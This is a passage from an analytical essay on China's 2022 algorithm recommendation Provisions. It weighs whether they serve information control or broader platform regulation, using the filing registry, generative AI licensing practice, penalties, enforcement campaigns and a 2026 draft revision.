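Creemers raised a different objection in DigiChina's collection. The draft covered internet companies but not the use of algorithms by government bodies, and he saw the same pattern in China's Personal Information Protection Law. Both gave people more rights as consumers or employees but avoided giving them strong, enforceable rights against the state. Sheehan agrees that the rules offer "meaningful protection" from companies but not from the party-state. He writes that this is simply the reality in China, though many foreign observers see it as a contradiction that defeats the purpose of such regulation.

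Article 20 offers delivery riders limited protection, since it gives platforms duties towards them but gives them no role in deciding how the algorithms should change. In February 2021, while the article was still in preparation, police also detained Chen Guojiang, who led an alliance of thousands of delivery workers. According to SupChina's *In China, delivery workers struggle against a rigged system* (2021), he had published a video a week earlier accusing Ele.me of withholding promised bonuses, and Ele.me had apologized. The authorities charged him with "picking quarrels".

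Users can turn off personalized recommendations, but no article lets them turn off the official content that Article 11 puts on front pages and trending lists. The CAC could therefore grant the consumer rights without giving up any control over information. Those rights are still worth having, since fairer prices help users whoever controls the news.

### How Sheehan combines the two readings

Sheehan accepts much of both readings. In his account, content control came first, and other people and agencies added their concerns as the rules took shape. They had many opportunities to do so, because the CAC has limited technical and legal expertise and may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation. This account explains better than either reading alone why rules that began with concerns about a news app also cover delivery riders' holidays.

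The order of events is clearer for the protections for workers than for those for users. In early 2019, the CAC asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee on AI and online content. The committee drafted a pledge for companies to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and "spread a positive and healthy online culture". The CAC's content rules later that year also told platforms to respect users' choices, without explaining how. User choice was part of the CAC's work on recommendation algorithms more than two years before the draft provisions, and well before the outcry over delivery riders.

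## The algorithm registry and the record of enforcement

The two readings predict different uses of the Provisions. If the main purpose is information control, the CAC would ask how platforms rank content and would act mostly over the content they show. If the Provisions are broad platform regulation, officials would also examine how algorithms set prices and pay, and would penalize companies that treat customers or workers badly.

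### Who must file, and when

Article 24 requires providers to make a filing if their recommendation service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The Provisions define neither phrase. Both seem to refer to a service's potential to shape opinion or bring people together for a cause, so the test is political rather than commercial. An online shop could overcharge millions of loyal customers without obviously meeting it. Under Article 23, regulators must grade algorithms by a longer list of factors, including the number of users and how much the software interferes with their behaviour, but that list does not determine who has to file.

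The provider has 10 working days after launching the service to submit its name, the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. The national or provincial internet regulator then has 30 working days to reply. If the documents are complete, it must accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. If they are incomplete, it must refuse and explain why. The provider then displays the number in its app or on its website, with a link to the public entry. It must report later changes within 10 working days and the end of the service within 20 working days.

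On this timetable, an algorithm can run for about eight weeks before the regulator answers. Article 25 also gives officials no power to reject a complete filing because they dislike the algorithm. But Article 27 requires the same providers to carry out a security assessment under separate state rules, and Article 28 allows the four agencies to inspect algorithms and demand technical help and data.

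### What the filings contain

The CAC opened the registry's website on 1 March 2022, and members of the public can look up filings there, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022). In August it released the first 30 entries, which included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found that most entries were a single page with six short answers, too general to reveal much. Weibo described its list of hot searches with what amounts to a formula:

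hot-search score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

A topic therefore rises as more people search for it, discuss it and pass it on, and the coefficient adjusts the total for how much users interact with the topic. Sheehan and Du point out that an outsider could have guessed most of this. The formula also has no term for official content, although Article 11 requires Weibo to present it in hot searches. Weibo's staff may add this content by hand, but the formula doesn't show how often.

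Companies tell the CAC more than they tell the public. The registry's user manual, which anyone could download, includes screenshots of the forms. On one form, companies enter the name and source of every dataset used to train the model, both open-source and self-built, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. On another, they must upload their security self-assessment as a PDF. The manual also lists sections titled "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism", but it doesn't show the questions in them.

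Some observers thought the state had obtained much more than this. Interconnected's *So Which Algorithms Do the Chinese Regulators Have*, a blog post from August 2022, called the first list monumental because a major regulator had "gained access to the algorithms" behind the products it oversees. Sheehan and Du, however, concluded that companies did not appear to be handing over algorithms or code, and doubted that the CAC had enough technical staff to understand everything it received. At one reported meeting, ByteDance employees had to explain their technology to CAC officials with metaphors and simplified language.

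The forms could serve either purpose. The self-assessment might cover control over public expression, and some filed algorithms find and dispose of illegal content. In other filings, companies discuss reducing harm to migrants who deliver food. Delivery software has little obvious connection to public opinion, so its presence in the registry suggests that companies or the CAC interpret the filing test broadly.

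The registry helps officials survey the industry more than it helps them monitor a feed. From a list of datasets, the CAC can tell which companies to question, but not why a particular story reached the top of Douyin on a particular evening. Sheehan and Du expected the CAC to build on this basic knowledge and demand more over time, as Chinese regulators had done with social media. There is some sign of this. In July 2026, nine agencies, including the commerce ministry, called for platforms to open necessary algorithm data to regulators, according to *一财社论：加强平台数据、算法等方面监管需要更多“工具”* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. Their request suggests that the registry did not already give regulators enough information.

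The registry gives the public much less information. Liu Tianlong (2025) complains in the Chinese law article *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* that the limits on the content of filings are unclear and that there is no proper disclosure mechanism. Liu also notes that lawyers disagree about what kind of legal act a filing is, a question that became more important when generative AI arrived.

### Whether filing became licensing

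In July 2023, China issued its Interim Measures for generative AI. Article 17 requires providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilize the public to follow the filing procedure in the 2022 Provisions, which use the same test. On paper, a chatbot that meets the test would go through the same process as a video feed.

Angela Zhang and Sheehan disagreed about how registration worked in practice. Zhang reported lawyers' observations that many AI firms only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launching a service. Sheehan wrote that regulators treated registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until a model's safety and security satisfied them. The difference matters because a licensing authority can keep a product off the market, whereas a registry mainly records that it exists.

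Bit Wise, a pseudonymous author, read Chinese policy documents and legal analysis for the ChinaTalk article *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, and between April and June 2024 interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the filing process. The lawyers described two parallel systems. The original algorithm filing was fairly easy and largely a formality. Public-facing generative AI usually had to go through a second filing as well, in which the company gave provincial officials test accounts before launch, along with a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company might have to retrain the model several times until the CAC was satisfied. The lawyers agreed that content control was the main concern.

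This evidence supports Sheehan's account of public-facing generative AI. A company could not formally fail, but it could keep adjusting its model indefinitely without getting permission to launch. Zhang's description fits the older filing better. The lawyers' accounts conflicted on some points, including whether provincial offices ran their own tests. Procedures also kept changing, so some companies may well have gone through the lighter process Zhang described.

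The licensing interpretation is weak for recommendation algorithms. Providers file after launch, and the lawyers' accounts suggest that officials rarely made the process difficult. The CAC was evidently willing to test a product's political output before release, but it built that system for chatbots, not feeds.

Having two systems also makes the totals easy to misread. Zhuang wrote in December 2026 that more than 1,300 generative AI services had completed filing, nearly seven times the 190 models that the CAC reported in August 2024. Zhuang mentions algorithm filing but gives no total for it, so we can't infer from the rise how many recommendation algorithms are on file. Even if there were a total, it could include one product more than once. Baidu's chatbot model ERNIE, for example, has one entry for its consumer service and another for its business customers.

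### The penalties on paper

Under Articles 31 and 32, the Provisions set their own penalty for breaching some duties and leave the penalties for breaching others entirely to other laws and rules.

| Kind of duty | Penalty in Article 31 | Left to other laws and rules by Article 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Content and public opinion | Database for spotting harmful content, labels on synthetic content (Article 9, first paragraph); user tags (10); manipulation (14) | Mainstream values (6); handling of illegal and harmful content (9, second paragraph); prominent display (11); news (13) |
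| Users, workers and competitors | Addiction (8); notice to users (16); off switch (17); complaints (22) | Competition (15); minors (18); older people (19); workers (20); prices (21) |
| Supervision | Internal management (7); filing (24); display of the filing number (26) | Security assessment (27); cooperation with inspectors (28) |

Article 31 applies only where no law or administrative regulation already provides a penalty. Officials start with a warning or public criticism and an order to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they order it to suspend updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. Article 33 sets the same range of fines for serious cases in which a company used false materials to obtain its filing.

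The maximum fine is about US$14,000, which is trivial for a company such as ByteDance. A suspension of new content is a more serious threat, because a news or video app would quickly lose its audience without it.

The division does not favour either reading. Article 32 does not show that the CAC never meant to enforce "mainstream value orientations", because the same argument would apply to delivery riders' pay and unfair prices. Other laws can also carry much heavier penalties. In July 2026, the market regulator fined the travel company Ctrip 5.179 billion yuan for abusing its dominant position, more than 50,000 times the maximum in Article 31. Yicai counts this among recent actions on algorithm-related violations, but a fine for abuse of dominance is not evidence that the 2022 Provisions themselves can be enforced effectively.

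### Campaigns and punishments

Much of the visible enforcement has come through campaigns, in which officials announce a list of problems, tell platforms to correct them and then inspect the results. The four-agency campaign on algorithms ran from November 2024 to February 2025. The table compares the targets TechNode reported at the start with the improvements by leading platforms that Yicai's editorial later described.

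| Subject | Announced target | Reported improvement | Reading it fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated trending topics | Yes | No | Information control |
| Extra weight for "positive energy" content | No | Yes | Information control |
| Information cocoons and variety of content | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Users' right to choose | No | Yes | Platform regulation |
| Transparency | No | Yes | Platform regulation |
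| Delivery riders' rights | Yes | No | Platform regulation |
| Price discrimination | Yes | No | Platform regulation |

A "no" means only that the subject is missing from that account, since neither account was a complete official list. Most of the announced targets concerned economic or social harms, but the editorial listed extra weight for positive energy first among the improvements. This is the most direct sign that the political language of Article 6 has affected how the software ranks content.

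Suppose an app estimates that a user has a 10% chance of watching a football clip to the end and an 8% chance of finishing a story about a new railway. The football clip would normally rank first, but if the app multiplies the score of approved content by 1.5, the railway story rises from 8 to 12 and ranks above it. These numbers are invented, and the editorial gives no real ones. Depending on its size, the weight might only break ties or could fill the feed with official stories.

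The CAC announced findings and further measures on 22 May 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced measures following special action*. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025) reported that in August, Beijing's internet regulator ordered major platforms to publish the principles, aims and operating mechanisms of their recommendation algorithms. Article 16 had required the same disclosures since March 2022. The order shows that officials cared about transparency but had tolerated poor compliance for more than three years.

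Punishments over trending lists fit the control reading better. In September 2025, Beijing's regulator, acting under the CAC's guidance, penalized Weibo and the video app Kuaishou after finding large amounts of celebrity gossip and trivia in their rankings. According to *Platforms punished for lack of oversight* (Luo and Li, 2025), it issued warnings, ordered corrections by a deadline and held the people responsible to account. The article does not list a fine. The case concerned taste more than politics, although removing gossip leaves more room for approved stories. It closely resembles the complaint about Weibo's film-star scandals that Qu linked to the Central Propaganda Department's guidelines in 2021.

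Regulators have since given more attention to the economic side. In January 2026, they issued a trial "negative list" of forbidden algorithm practices in food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, online shopping, travel and ticketing. Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) lists discriminatory allocation of orders, unfair pricing and excessive delivery penalties among the problems. In May, the CAC reported progress but, according to Yicai, complained that some platforms corrected only selected problems or waited for rivals to move first. It promised special inspections. In September, Beijing's market regulator opened investigations into Meituan and three travel platforms over high commissions and opaque algorithms.

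The consumer and worker protections are more than symbolic. Officials have pursued them as well as the content duties, but with different tools. The CAC and its local offices police feeds through campaigns, warnings and orders, while the market regulator can impose heavy fines under competition law. The size of the fines is a poor guide to political priorities, because a platform that depends on the CAC's goodwill may change its trending list after only a warning.

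### What removal figures leave out

According to Zhuang, between 2021 and 2025 the CAC ran more than 60 "Clear and Bright" campaigns, removed 828 million items of illegal or harmful information and acted against 170 million accounts. These totals include 14 months before the Provisions took effect, and they cover problems such as online abuse and fan-club quarrels as well as algorithms. They do not measure how platforms rank the content that remains.

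A better test of Article 11 would compare the share of official content in trending lists before and after March 2022, ideally on several platforms and with the same method. The Tow Center's interviews about pinned articles cannot provide this comparison because they predate the Provisions. A high share of official content before the Provisions would show that platforms already promoted it, and only a later increase could suggest that the Provisions had an effect. A researcher would still have to separate that effect from those of the 2019 rules and informal instructions given by phone.

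### From Xi's speech to the 2026 draft

In the official summary of the Politburo study session of 28 November 2025, translated in CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party*, Xi asks for stronger "guidance" of platforms. His language is firmer in the fuller text that *Qiushi* published a year later, *使互联网成为思想引领、道德培育、文化传承的重要阵地* (2026), where he calls for guidance and constraint (约束). In the same sentence, he tells platforms to standardize their use of algorithms and prevent the abuse of traffic. Xi also wanted officials to use licences and economic rewards and penalties to make platforms take responsibility. The speech supports the control reading most strongly, but Xi also asks for action against addictive design and data leaks.

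The CAC is now trying to put some of the algorithm rules into higher-ranking legislation. On 3 July 2026, it published a new draft revision of the Internet Information Services Measures, an administrative regulation from 2000 that ranks above departmental rules such as the 2022 Provisions. It took comments until 2 August. The revision would expand the Measures from 27 articles to 94, according to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026).

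Two of the draft's algorithm clauses, on user tags and manipulated rankings, closely follow Articles 10 and 14, according to the state broadcaster's summary in 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026). The clause on rankings replaces Article 14's "influencing" (影响) online public opinion with "disrupting" (扰乱) it. This change would remove much of the conflict with Article 11, since a platform influences opinion when it moves a state news story up its list, but officials would hardly consider that disruptive.

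The draft also contains protections that fit the broader reading. According to Yicai's news brief of 3 July 2026, it would bar companies from forcing people to use AI-based information services and give more protection to workers whose jobs are directly connected with platforms.

The draft's political language is closer to the Propaganda Department's than that of the 2022 Provisions. Article 12, in the text attached to the CAC's notice of 3 July 2026, requires people who work in internet information services to uphold the correct political direction, public opinion orientation and value orientation. The Guiding Opinions, which the Department signed, use the same formula, but the Provisions do not. Article 12 also gives the state press and publication authority a part in setting qualifications for online news staff. The Department has run that authority since 2018, so the draft gives the Department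 a more visible role than the Provisions do, although that role covers people and not algorithms.

The revision was still unfinished at the start of December 2026, when Zhuang listed it as a future task, along with tighter management of trending lists and better mechanisms for distributing traffic. If adopted, the revised Measures could also change the penalties for violations involving user tags and manipulated rankings. Any penalty in an administrative regulation overrides Article 31, so the Measures could replace the 100,000-yuan limit without the CAC having to amend the Provisions.
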